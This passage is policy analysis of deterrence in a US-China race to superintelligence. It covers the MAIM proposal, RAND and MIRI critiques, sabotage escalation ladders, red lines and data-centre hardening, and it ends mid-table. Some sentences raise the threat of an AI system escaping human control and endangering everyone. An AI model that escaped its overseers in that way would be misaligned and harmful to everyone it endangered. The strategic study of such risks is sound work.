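On this view, a state has two reasons to fear a rival that comes close to building superintelligence. The rival might succeed and gain a strategic monopoly, or it might lose control of an AI system that then endangered everyone. Either prospect gives the state a reason to intervene, and reassurance about one can make the other look worse. Careful safety work, for example, makes an accident less likely but makes a superintelligence that obeys the rival more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the proposal's critics, add that even a country's allies would have reason to worry about a loss of control.

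Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could act on this fear because the largest AI projects are hard to protect. These projects depend on huge data centres, and no current defence can shield a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. A government could build underground, but they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the machines would be difficult, and adding many more chips later would be even harder. Spies and hackers might still get in, and a rival could intervene during the years of construction or threaten something unrelated to AI. Critics doubt that sabotage would hold back a determined government for long, but Hendrycks and colleagues think the risk is large enough to change its plans.

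A state that bids for dominance must therefore expect its rivals to disable its project before it is complete, so it holds back. Its rivals hold back for the same reason, and no state builds superintelligence alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff the default because it requires no treaty, only governments that understand their position. MAD would remain in force, and MAIM would add another shared vulnerability.

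Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction that such a standoff will arise from the recommendation that governments should strengthen it. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead. He then gives rough probabilities for three claims, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true:

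- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which is low for what MAIM's proponents call the default. But Delaney's calculation counts only cases in which China attacks. It leaves out cases in which the threat deters the United States from ever making a bid, although MAIM would then have worked perfectly.

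The claim about what China will expect is about its leaders' beliefs, which could be mistaken. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Karl Mueller, another contributor, argues that fear of a disarming breakthrough could lead to a preventive attack even if the breakthrough is technically impossible. So the pressures behind MAIM could arise even if superintelligence would not be decisive, and states might then fight over a danger that did not exist.

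### A ladder for sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses to a dangerous project on an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the most severe:

1. Espionage against AI developers
2. Covert sabotage of their projects
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them
4. Physical attacks on those facilities
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI

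They want each government to know this ladder and to know that the other knows it too. Otherwise the victim of a cyberattack on one data centre might mistake it for the start of a general war. Like Kahn's ladder, it should help leaders stop at an intermediate step. A minor attack can also serve as a warning, giving the victim a chance to abandon its project before a major one. Delaney expects that China would begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate.

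But the secrecy of the lower rungs limits how much warning they can give. Covert sabotage is attractive because it avoids a public confrontation. However, a government that mistakes it for an accident loses time on its project without learning anything about its rival's resolve, and one that does suspect sabotage may blame the wrong country.

MAIM's proponents want states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects so that they never have to consider missiles. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, their TIME article presenting MAIM to a general audience, argues that a credible threat of attack is probably the best defence and calls for the United States to expand its capabilities. Washington is likely to welcome that advice, but it will be much harder to persuade an American government to leave its own country's projects open to Chinese attack, which MAIM also requires.

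### Keeping the projects exposed

Hendrycks and colleagues want understandings that neither side will fortify its AI projects against the other, with the ABM Treaty as the precedent. They think even rumours of fortification could cause alarm, because a state that makes its data centres invulnerable appears to be preparing a bid for dominance.

Some protection would still be necessary. The authors want companies to keep out terrorists and disloyal employees, which they regard as much more urgent than keeping out a superpower. Delaney writes more bluntly that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose "cybersecurity level 5", the standard meant to withstand the most capable states. A strategy of superiority requires the opposite, because a leader that wants to stay far ahead has to prevent the theft of its best models. If China can sabotage a project, it can probably also steal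 from it. Advocates of MAIM may be able to accept some theft, because it narrows the gap that frightens the weaker side. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to leave projects open to cyberattack. If they became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a state that wanted to stop one could only threaten to hit it with missiles, a more dangerous step on the escalation ladder. This is a strong argument for restraint in securing projects, but a government would find that restraint hard to verify. Satellites could count the interceptors that the ABM Treaty limited, whereas a company's computer security is much less visible. The company also has ordinary commercial reasons to improve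 it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that states build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with many of their missile silos. An attack on a remote data centre would kill fewer people and so might be less likely to start a war. It would also be easier to order, which makes the threat more believable but could tempt a government to attack too soon.

Inspections would help states tell dangerous AI projects from ordinary ones. A data centre used to answer customers' questions is no reason for sabotage, but from outside it may look much like one used to train a superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let unarmed foreign aircraft fly over their territory to show that they were not hiding military preparations. The paper suggests that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it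 complies with an agreement, without revealing trade secrets that a human inspector would remember.

According to the paper, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours halting frontier AI development, objects that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect, and it may need inspections to detect it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more hopeful, because states can increase both their visibility into rival projects and their ability to sabotage them. Espionage could supply enough information for a first, crude threat, and inspections could improve on it later. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder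 than the proposal assumes. Politics is also an obstacle. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported that safety measures were technically feasible but that the United States and China remained at odds.

If relations improved, states could agree to replace espionage with verification, and sabotage with "joint off-switches" that would let them shut down a dangerous project together. Under the proposal, governments would also track advanced chips and prevent smuggling, because deterrence would not work on terrorists or reckless regimes that acquired enough chips.

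### Pre-emption instead of retaliation

MAIM's name invites comparison with MAD, and the TIME article encouraged it by warning that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM lacks features that made MAD work, including reliable retaliation and clear attribution of attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAD threatens to punish an attack that has already happened, whereas under MAIM a state disables a project because it looks like an imminent threat. They add that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who would carry it out.

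| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What is under threat | The attacker's cities and industry | The rival's AI project and, at the top of the ladder, its other assets |
| When the penalty falls | After a nuclear attack | Before the AI project succeeds |
| What must survive | Enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after a first strike | Each side's ability to disable the other's project |
| What each side must see | That the other can retaliate, and who launched an attack | How far the other's project has got, and whether it is dangerous |

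The most important difference between MAD and MAIM is the timing of the penalty. Under MAD, a state with a secure second strike can wait in a crisis because it will still be able to retaliate later. Under MAIM, a state that relies on sabotage may lose its chance if it waits too long, since the rival's AI could become capable of defending itself or could already have provided a decisive advantage. The state can therefore have reason to act early. Analysts at RAND call the result a hair-trigger balance, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war.

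Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to early or mistaken attacks. They argue that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, which at least adds inspections and an agreed escalation ladder. Their argument seems right about the fear of falling behind but is less convincing about sabotage, because a government that adopts MAIM will also develop better means of attack and prepare its officials to use them. Whether MAIM makes the race safer depends on how many of the stabilising measures are adopted with it.

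Hendrycks and Khoja's description of MAIM as pre-emption is also debatable. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but in Cold War terms, an attack on a project that might become dangerous in a year is preventive, not pre-emptive. They would say that states will regard a rival's unilateral superintelligence project as an imminent threat to their existence. Even so, the attacker would be acting on a forecast about a technology nobody has built, and the victim might sincerely believe its project was harmless.

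Rehman and colleagues at RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this description better fits an attempt to gain total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They accept that few people now see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect opinion to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They point out that mutually assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

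Hendrycks and Khoja also expect less of MAIM than MAD's supporters expect of MAD. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, while MAIM would only have to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states could move to a system that they could verify. *Against racing to AGI* notes that racing speeds up a state's AI development, whereas mutual deterrence slows both sides down. The original MAIM paper says that the standoff should not last for decades and that any later attempt at automated AI research should take place under close oversight and without intense competition.

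Whether the extra time is worth the danger depends on judgements about AI safety and nuclear war that MAIM cannot settle. Delaney compares three futures: MAIM leads to a negotiated slowdown, MAIM leads to nuclear war, or China does nothing and the United States builds superintelligence alone. People may accept a considerable risk of war to get a long pause if they think researchers will almost certainly fail to make superintelligence safe without one. They may not accept that risk if they think the safety problem is fairly easy, or that nuclear war would ruin humanity's long-term future.

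### Automated AI research as a red line

A penalty deters a rival only if it depends on what the rival does, so MAIM needs a red line, an act that would trigger sabotage. Hendrycks proposes automated AI research as that line. His example, which MIRI quotes, is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing research with no human involvement. He expects such a project would take months to produce superintelligence, and that rivals could detect and disrupt it in that time. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from the current use of AI to assist human researchers.

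MIRI's main objection is that this line comes very late. If AI systems could go from automating research to superintelligence in days or weeks, a rival might not have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the interval at months to years, and that if it proved too short, inspections could help states enforce an earlier limit. That answer is reasonable if the inspections already exist, but they would take time to negotiate, and a government might not learn that it needed them until after the dangerous research had begun.

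A state could also approach the line gradually. AI might do 60 per cent of a company's research one year and 80 per cent the next, with no single step large enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this "salami slicing". MIRI expects the speedup from AI assistance to increase smoothly, which would make it hard to say when a company had crossed the line. By Amodei's account, AI has already begun to speed up AI research. MIRI would prefer limits on producing advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centres. These limits would be easier to monitor but would delay some of the benefits of AI.

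Hendrycks and Khoja do not think deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that although nobody knows exactly what a Russian pilot near NATO territory would have to do for NATO to shoot him down, Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure NATO would never fire.

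These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but they fit MAIM imperfectly. The Volt Typhoon hackers caused no blackout, but they got into American infrastructure. If the American threat had any effect on them, it deterred the attack but not the preparations for it. Under MAIM, a state has to prevent the preparations themselves, because a completed superintelligence might be impossible to stop.

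An ambiguous line can still have an advantage over a precise one. If China announced that it would attack only when AI did 90 per cent of American research, an American company might stop at 89. If China refused to name a figure, the company would face a growing risk as it automated more of its work, and might stop sooner. This resembles Schelling's series of wires. Ambiguity works only if both governments have a similar idea of which direction is dangerous, so Hendrycks and Khoja combine it with continuing talks about how each side would respond to particular developments. If talks failed, the first minor attacks would have to convey that a state had gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the victim of an anonymous attack would not know whom it had alarmed.

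### Whether losing a project is enough of a penalty

Rehman and colleagues doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. A state that ignores the threat loses at most its project, which it would also lose by complying, so it may as well try. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a state that refrains from attacking keeps its cities.

The objection holds when sabotage would leave a state no worse off than giving up. Suppose the state values success at 100 and both giving up and being sabotaged at 0. Any chance of success then makes the attempt worthwhile, so the threat of sabotage could deter the state only if failure were certain. The other cases in the table change one or more of these assumptions, and all the figures are illustrative.

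| Situation | Value of success | Loss if sabotage succeeds | Value of the alternative | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage costs no more than giving up | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| The state also loses its investment | 100 | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| The rival also attacks other assets | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| As above, but success is worth ten times as much | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 91% |
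| The state loses its investment, but could pursue safer AI instead | 100 | 10 | 30 | 64% |

MIRI makes a similar argument in terms of denial and punishment. Disabling a project is denial, and MIRI expects it to cause delays without guaranteeing failure. A state that thinks its survival is at stake may accept that risk. Punishing the state by attacking its other assets would be a stronger deterrent, as the 50 per cent figure suggests, but would also be much more likely to lead to war. The essay *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that if leaders think superintelligence would bring almost unlimited gains, a penalty that would stop an ordinary military adventure may look small.

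Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a state from pursuing superintelligence. Rivals can push the state towards safer methods by tying the threat of sabotage to especially dangerous ones, such as automated AI research. Rehman and colleagues compare a dangerous project with no project, but a state might instead run a slower programme that its rivals would tolerate. In the last row of the table, that programme is worth 30, and the chance of sabotage needed to deter the dangerous project falls from 91 to 64 per cent. The reply is therefore strong, provided that rivals can tell the two kinds of programme apart and will leave the safer one alone.

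Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a state determined to go ahead would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Its refusal to negotiate would show rivals that it was hostile, and they could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". The expense would slow the project, but successful protection would also reduce the chance of sabotage. And if rivals are already considering those next steps, deterrence has failed and they are deciding whether to fight. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue superintelligence regardless of the consequences if it foresaw such a response.

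MIRI grants that governments are often averse to risk. One that faced a high chance of wasting an enormous investment might hold back even if the average return favoured going ahead. But leaders can also take unusual risks when they fear inaction will be worse. The table is based on the assumption that inaction is safe. If American leaders suspected a secret Chinese project, giving up their own would no longer be worth 0, because they might be giving up their only protection. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is to keep rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other". The United States could then hold back, because it would expect to discover a Chinese bid in time and be able to disable it.

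## The view that stability needs resilience instead of vulnerability

Keeping data centres exposed might discourage a bid for dominance, but it also gives a frightened rival a reason to attack first. Several analysts at RAND criticise MAIM for this reason. In their view, nuclear peace depended on forces that could survive an attack, and AI rivals need something similar.

Mazarr writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", because it makes peace depend on each state's readiness to attack first. He grants that both superpowers toyed with first-strike weapons and doctrines for fighting a nuclear war, but he thinks their senior leaders always recognised that large nuclear strikes were futile. This account is slightly oversimplified, given how vulnerable Soviet submarines turned out to be. But that vulnerability weakened the Cold War balance, so it hardly supports basing a new balance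 on vulnerability.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept this contrast with MAD, but they think that a balance based on pre-emption can be made more stable.

### The hair-trigger objection

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to the MAIM proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the month the proposal appeared. In Mazarr's later summary of their argument, no obvious threshold marks when a rival's AI project becomes intolerable, and intelligence about its progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and could easily misread what it saw. The three analysts warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

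A hypothetical example shows how poor information and high stakes combine. Suppose state A has a 5 per cent chance in any given month of being close to a decisive breakthrough. State B watches for a warning sign, such as a jump in electricity use at A's data centres. The sign appears in 80 per cent of the months when a breakthrough is close and in 20 per cent of the months when it is not. When B sees the sign, the chance that a breakthrough is close is only about 17 per cent, so roughly five alarms in six are false.

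Whether B attacks depends on how much it expects to lose if A succeeds. With the earlier payoffs, B loses 60 if A succeeds and 20 if it launches an attack that is sure to prevent this. B therefore attacks only if A's chance of success is above one in three, so it ignores the sign. But if B expects to lose 200 from A's success, it should attack at any chance above 10 per cent, and the same unreliable sign is enough. B then attacks on evidence that is usually wrong, without having miscalculated or wanting a war, because it thinks waiting would be worse.

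Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race itself, and write that if states are rational and do not cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable". In the example, B's fear does come from A's project, and B would feel it even if nobody had proposed MAIM. The inspections proposed under MAIM would also help. If they cut the false alarms B might act on from 20 per cent of the quiet months to 2 per cent, there would be a 68 per cent chance of a breakthrough when the sign appeared.

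This is a good argument for inspections, but a weaker one for keeping data centres exposed. If B's attack were unlikely to work, B would have no reason to attack even if it believed a false alarm.

Rehman and colleagues also argued that MAIM could reward haste, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack. They doubted that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This last objection seems to conflict with the warning about a hair trigger, since an attack that cannot succeed should not tempt anyone. Both can be true if leaders overestimate what their attack would achieve, or if they are frightened enough to try it anyway.

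### Resilient Equilibrium

In 2026 Mazarr proposed an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It would begin with the United States and China formally committing not to attack each other's AI projects, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of such attacks. Washington could include the commitment in its published doctrine and back it with some transparency about its forces. It could also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that China would not expect to be subjugated with them. The two governments might also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

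Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* suggests that pledges would be weakest when AGI seems close. It models a slightly different promise, to hold back from racing to AGI, as a game in which each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. In every later period until AGI arrives, each state chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. The threat of punishment deters less cheating as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish it. For example, if cheating brings a gain of 10 and the victim can impose a penalty of 2 a month, the penalty deters cheating when AGI is a year away but not when it is four months away.

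The same problem could undermine a promise not to attack, since the temptation to break it would be greatest just before the rival succeeded. Some violations would be easier to detect, because a state could not hide a missile strike on a data centre. But it could still carry out covert sabotage and deny it. RAND also found that a state that cannot monitor its own AI industry cannot prove that it is complying. Domestic licensing and incident reporting would therefore also help a state prove its compliance to others.

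Fear of a shared disaster gives the two sides another reason to keep their word. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that cooperation could become possible once his model of the race included growing dangers from misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI. The *Hold Back* study found that a state has some reason not to cheat if it expects to share in the catastrophe it risks, but that only the fear of being caught will deter a state that would cheat simply to reach AGI first.

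Resilient Equilibrium also requires good intelligence gathering. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, including which abilities are advancing fastest, and to be able to tell who is behind an attack. He expects such knowledge to become more important than reports on rival armed forces. He also wants continued investment in AI, so that the United States never falls decisively behind and has no cause for a desperate act. This goal is more modest than the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic recommends, though Beijing might again struggle to distinguish between the two.

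The most important part of Mazarr's proposal is resilience, which *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Mazarr would spread AI infrastructure over many sites, conceal parts of it, defend it against physical and digital attack, and build spare capacity. To strengthen the rest of society, he would better protect power and water systems, greatly improve cybersecurity, plan for disasters, and practice operating when important systems have failed. A state with these preparations could still retaliate by many means after an attack, so a rival could not expect to escape retaliation.

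Spare data centres deter by denial, because an attack on some of them would not stop the American AI programme. They are not retaliatory weapons, and the United States could still launch its nuclear missiles if it lost all of them. Protecting submarines, communications and the power grid preserves the country's ability to retaliate, so it deters by punishment and most closely resembles a Cold War second-strike capability.

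Mazarr wants each side to feel confident about what the other is doing, but he also recommends hiding parts of the AI infrastructure. These aims conflict, because American intelligence would have a harder job if China followed the same advice. Hardened missile silos avoided this problem because satellites could count them. AI projects might be protected in a similar way, by dispersing and defending sites whose location and size the other side knows. Inspectors would still have the harder task of finding out what the computers were doing.

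### AGI Rideout

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the race itself is dangerous. If the United States and China both believe that the first to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, each may take risks that it would otherwise refuse. The strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster during the race, whatever course AI takes, and keep its long-term options open. It does not aim to win the race or slow it.

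The term "rideout" comes from nuclear planning. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller explains that a country that could ride out a nuclear attack did not have to respond immediately. He and Frelinger apply the word to a much longer period. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack might disarm it. By the later 1960s, both had arsenals that could survive one, so leaders could wait a day without risking their country's survival, and crises became less intense. Frelinger, who began his career at RAND as a nuclear analyst, says the change made errors and misunderstandings less dangerous.

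Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to get through the arrival of advanced AI in the same way. They compare it to shooting the rapids on an unmapped river, where staying upright is a large part of success. Here they also disagree with MAIM, which depends on governments holding back dangerous projects when they fear the consequences. Mueller thinks governments have limited ability to influence the technology and cannot see very far ahead.

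Frelinger and Mueller want the data centres, chips, power and people behind AI to keep working under attack. They also want the United States to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. If an attack on American data centres would achieve little, China has less reason to try one. And if a Chinese advance in drones or cyberattacks would not bring a quick victory, China has less reason to exploit it, and the United States has less reason to attack before China achieves it.

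The second aim may be harder. A submarine that could hide from the enemy in 1968 could probably still hide a few years later, but a defence against one generation of AI-designed weapons might fail against the next. The comparison with the nuclear transition also assumes that there will be time to adapt. "Time Allowed for Adaptation in Nuclear Strategy—That Won't Hold for AGI", an essay listed on RAND's *Research and Commentary* page, proposes that states may have to deliberately build the security arrangements that give them freedom to act, which were taken for granted in the nuclear era. Frelinger and Mueller could answer that this is a reason to start sooner. But if AI changes faster than governments can build defences, the United States might never reach its equivalent of the late 1960s.

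### The assumption that AI will arrive gradually

Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout both depend on advanced AI arriving over some years, and faster in some fields than in others. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", with no single moment when one state could impose its will on the others. He thinks biology, scientific discovery in general and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Researchers must still validate any breakthrough AI produces, and factories must build something with it. Frelinger likewise expects uneven development to make the transition longer than some people imagine.

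If they are right, a state that falls behind loses something at each step, but seldom enough to justify a war. It also has time to copy the leader or find a countermeasure. Another RAND paper goes further and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead in the longer competition. A government that believed this would be much less afraid of coming second.

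Mazarr thinks the more likely danger is a series of smaller emergencies. Someone might use AI to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, or an AI system might cause harm that nobody intended. He expects few of the deliberate attacks to come from another great power. Having hospitals and power companies that could recover quickly would help in most of these cases, but threatening to bomb Chinese data centres would not.

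Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Mazarr about the speed of change, because they think fully automated AI research could make even a lead of months decisive. They note that most of the leading AI companies are planning for this, and argue that no state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong. They think the smaller steps Mazarr describes might lead up to a sudden change that a country's defences could not withstand.

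Delaney takes MAIM's scenario seriously, but he does not think that reaching superintelligence a week before China would automatically make the United States supreme, because the outcome depends on the gap in capabilities. If Chinese AI always remained nearly as good, China would probably keep its power. An intelligence explosion matters because it could turn a lead of weeks into a very large gap in capabilities. So RAND's proposals depend less on whether AI becomes superhuman than on whether the second state can stay close behind.

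Mazarr accepts that leaders who wrongly expect a sudden, decisive breakthrough may still attack. He thinks neither government currently sees the competition that way, because American officials assume they can stay ahead and Chinese experts generally expect a gradual contest in which applications matter as much as the best models. He also accepts that a single profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this.

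Mazarr's argument that AI progress will probably be gradual weakens the objection he and his colleagues made to MAIM, that it could create a hair-trigger balance. Such a balance is most likely when states think they could lose everything by waiting a month. If progress is visibly slow and uneven, a state has less reason to attack in a hurry, even if it has adopted MAIM. The objection is therefore most persuasive if progress is rapid, which Mazarr considers unlikely, or if leaders mistakenly believe it is. If progress is gradual, the better objection is that MAIM prepares governments to attack for little benefit.

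### Whether to harden data centres

The two sides draw opposite lessons from the Cold War partly because a data centre has no exact nuclear counterpart. Mazarr treats it rather like a missile silo, which both superpowers hardened so that neither could gain by attacking first. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it more like the cities left exposed by the ABM Treaty, which they cite as their precedent. But protecting a missile only preserved a state's ability to retaliate, whereas a protected data centre might produce a weapon that lets its owner win.

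This makes hardening both useful and dangerous, as the same payoffs show. Suppose that A spreads and defends its data centres until B's attack, which still lowers B's payoff by 20, has only a one-in-three chance of preventing the loss of 60. B then gains nothing by attacking, even if B is certain that A will succeed, so crisis stability has improved a great deal.

But A now goes ahead with the dangerous project. In the earlier case of a state that could pursue safer AI instead, the chance of sabotage had to reach 64 per cent to deter that project, and that chance is now 33 per cent. B is less likely to start a war, but it has also lost its means of stopping a bid for dominance.

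The RAND analysts' best answer is to make the bid less rewarding. Suppose B hides its submarines better, protects its power grid and keeps its own AI close behind, so that it would lose only 15 if A succeeded. B would then have no reason to launch an attack that would lose it 20, even if A's data centres were completely exposed. A would also gain less from the project. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument against hardening applies to AI projects, so a government could take these measures without giving up MAIM. This part of the RAND programme seems worthwhile on either view, provided the measures do not look like preparations for an attack.

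The disagreement is stronger over the AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that "an opaque, heavily hardened race for superintelligence" would invite panic and uncontrolled escalation. They group secrecy with protection here, but the two affect a rival differently.

| | The rival can see the project | The rival cannot see the project |
|---|---|---|
| The project is exposed | The rival can stop a bid for dominance, but may attack too early | The rival can attack but has to guess when, so false alarms are most dangerous |
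| The project is protected | The rival gains little by attacking, but may watch a bid succeed | The rival can neither follow a bid nor stop it, and may assume the worst |

MAIM aims to keep projects exposed and visible, and Hendrycks and Khoja fear projects that are protected and hidden. Mazarr recommends transparency, which would tend to produce protected projects that rivals can see, but he also advises concealment, which would tend to produce hidden ones. Hendrycks and Khoja's warning therefore applies strongly to concealment, but it applies to visible protection only if what rivals see frightens them enough.

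If progress is gradual and the second-place state stays close behind, visible protection is the better policy. A rival can watch a project advance without expecting to be conquered, and neither side has much to gain by attacking. MAIM would then add a constant risk of war to prevent an outcome that was already unlikely.

The case for keeping projects exposed is much stronger if automated AI research could produce a decisive advantage within months. Better-defended power grids would do little to protect the weaker side against a state that could overcome nuclear deterrence, so the weaker side would want some way to stop the project. It would also want to be able to stop the project if the leader were about to lose control of its AI, and dispersed, heavily defended computers would be harder for outsiders to shut down. But these are also the conditions in which a false alarm is most likely to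 start a war. Hardening projects can therefore be dangerous, as MAIM's proponents argue, even if their critics are right that leaving projects exposed is dangerous too.

Chessen (2026) argues in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* that seven typical strategies for superintelligence, including deterrence, acceleration and a moratorium, all rely on unresolved assumptions. He therefore wants the United States to preserve its freedom of action, because committing too early or too late would close off options. This is sensible for decisions that can wait, but large data centres take years to build, and their designers have to choose now how much protection to include.

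While new defences were being built, a rival that could disable a project today but not in three years might decide to act before they were ready. The superpowers faced a similar situation in the 1960s, and neither attacked to stop the other from protecting its missiles. They had less to fear from waiting, though, because a missile safe in its silo did not bring its owner closer to a monopoly. If the United States and China protected their AI projects at about the same pace and told each other what they were building, neither would lose leverage so suddenly. If only the leader did so, the rival might see the construction as the start of a bid for dominance.

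## The view that mutual dependence restrains both sides

The United States and China can already seriously harm each other without sabotaging a data centre, because each can refuse to sell things the other needs. Chinese AI companies want chips that nobody can design or make without American technology. American factories get most of their refined rare earths from China, and these metals are used in the magnets of missiles and electric motors. Some analysts find this reassuring because each country's ability to damage the other's economy gives both a reason for restraint, even if neither threatens an attack.

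Cold War strategists had little reason to study restraint from mutual dependence. The United States and the Soviet Union had separate economies from the start, so neither could gain much from export controls (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In *Chips & tokens at the fault lines*, Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) call the American and Chinese position "economic MAD", but warn that "destruction" here means economic disruption.

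### Dependence as leverage and as restraint

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that when two countries depend on each other unequally, the one that needs the relationship less has power over the other. In his obituary of Nye, *Joseph S. Nye Jr* (2025), Keohane applies this to American tariffs. A trade deficit gives a country leverage because it can easily hurt its partners by blocking their goods. But Keohane expects that using this leverage will drive a large state such as China to become self-reliant, even if that is expensive.

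Nye also described a form of restraint that needs no retaliation. In a passage that Foreign Policy Blogs (2016) published, he defined "entanglement" as interdependence that makes a successful attack harm the attacker as well as the victim. In 2009, for example, the Chinese armed forces wanted to dump some of China's dollar reserves to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank objected that China would lose heavily too, and the government kept the dollars. Entanglement is a mild version of the mutual destruction penalty. The case for economic MAD relies on both entanglement and ordinary deterrence by punishment, such as a threat to stop selling minerals if the other side stops selling chips.

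In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, which gives lasting power to any state with legal authority over a hub. Keohane and Nye were more hopeful and expected imbalances in these networks to shrink over time. A state with that authority can cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint" effect) or use the hub to learn what the adversary is doing (the "panopticon" effect). To do either, it also needs suitable institutions at home. The United States and its allies could cut banks off from the main financial messaging network, but Washington had no comparable way to cut a country off from the internet.

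If Farrell and Newman are right, dependence restrains both sides only when each controls a hub that the other cannot avoid. China has been developing the legal tools to exercise such control. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that China's October 2025 export controls resembled the American rules that cover foreign goods made with American technology.

### When a threat to cut supply works

Dependence has to meet four conditions to deter. Both sides must be able to see it, since a government that has overlooked a supplier will not fear losing it. Cutting off the supply must hurt both sides, and the harm must be roughly equal. Both must also need a long time to end their dependence. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues similarly that a chokepoint's power depends on stockpiles and the time needed to approve new suppliers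 and build new plants, as well as on market share.

A small example shows why balance matters. Suppose state A would gain 10 by tightening its chip controls, and state B would lose 15. B threatens to respond with a ban on mineral exports, which would lose B 6 in sales and leave A worse off by 25. Once the ban was in place, A would do better to reverse the change than to endure the ban. B therefore has good reason to carry out the threat, because it would lose at most 6 and recover 15. A foresees this and leaves its controls as they are.

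If A instead had stockpiles and other suppliers, it would lose only 4 from the ban. A would keep its controls and still gain 6 overall. The ban would raise B's total loss from 15 to 21 without getting the controls lifted, so B would probably not impose it. When one side would lose much less than the other, the other side's threat is too weak to deter it and hard to believe.

New refineries could move A from the first case to the second. If A will have them in five years, it can wait until then to tighten its controls safely. B can foresee this and may want to use its leverage before losing it, much as a state that expects to fall behind may prefer to attack early.

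The size of the penalty also limits what it can deter. A loss of 25 outweighs a gain of 10, but a state that values superintelligence at 100 would accept that loss if its chance of success were above one in four. Trade threats can probably deter export controls and tariffs much better than they can deter a bid for dominance.

### The AI supply chain

| Dependence | Visible to both | Costly to both | Balanced | Slow to escape |
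|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Partly, since smuggling and rented computers hide some of it | Yes | China loses more | Yes, 5 to 10 years for the hardest parts |
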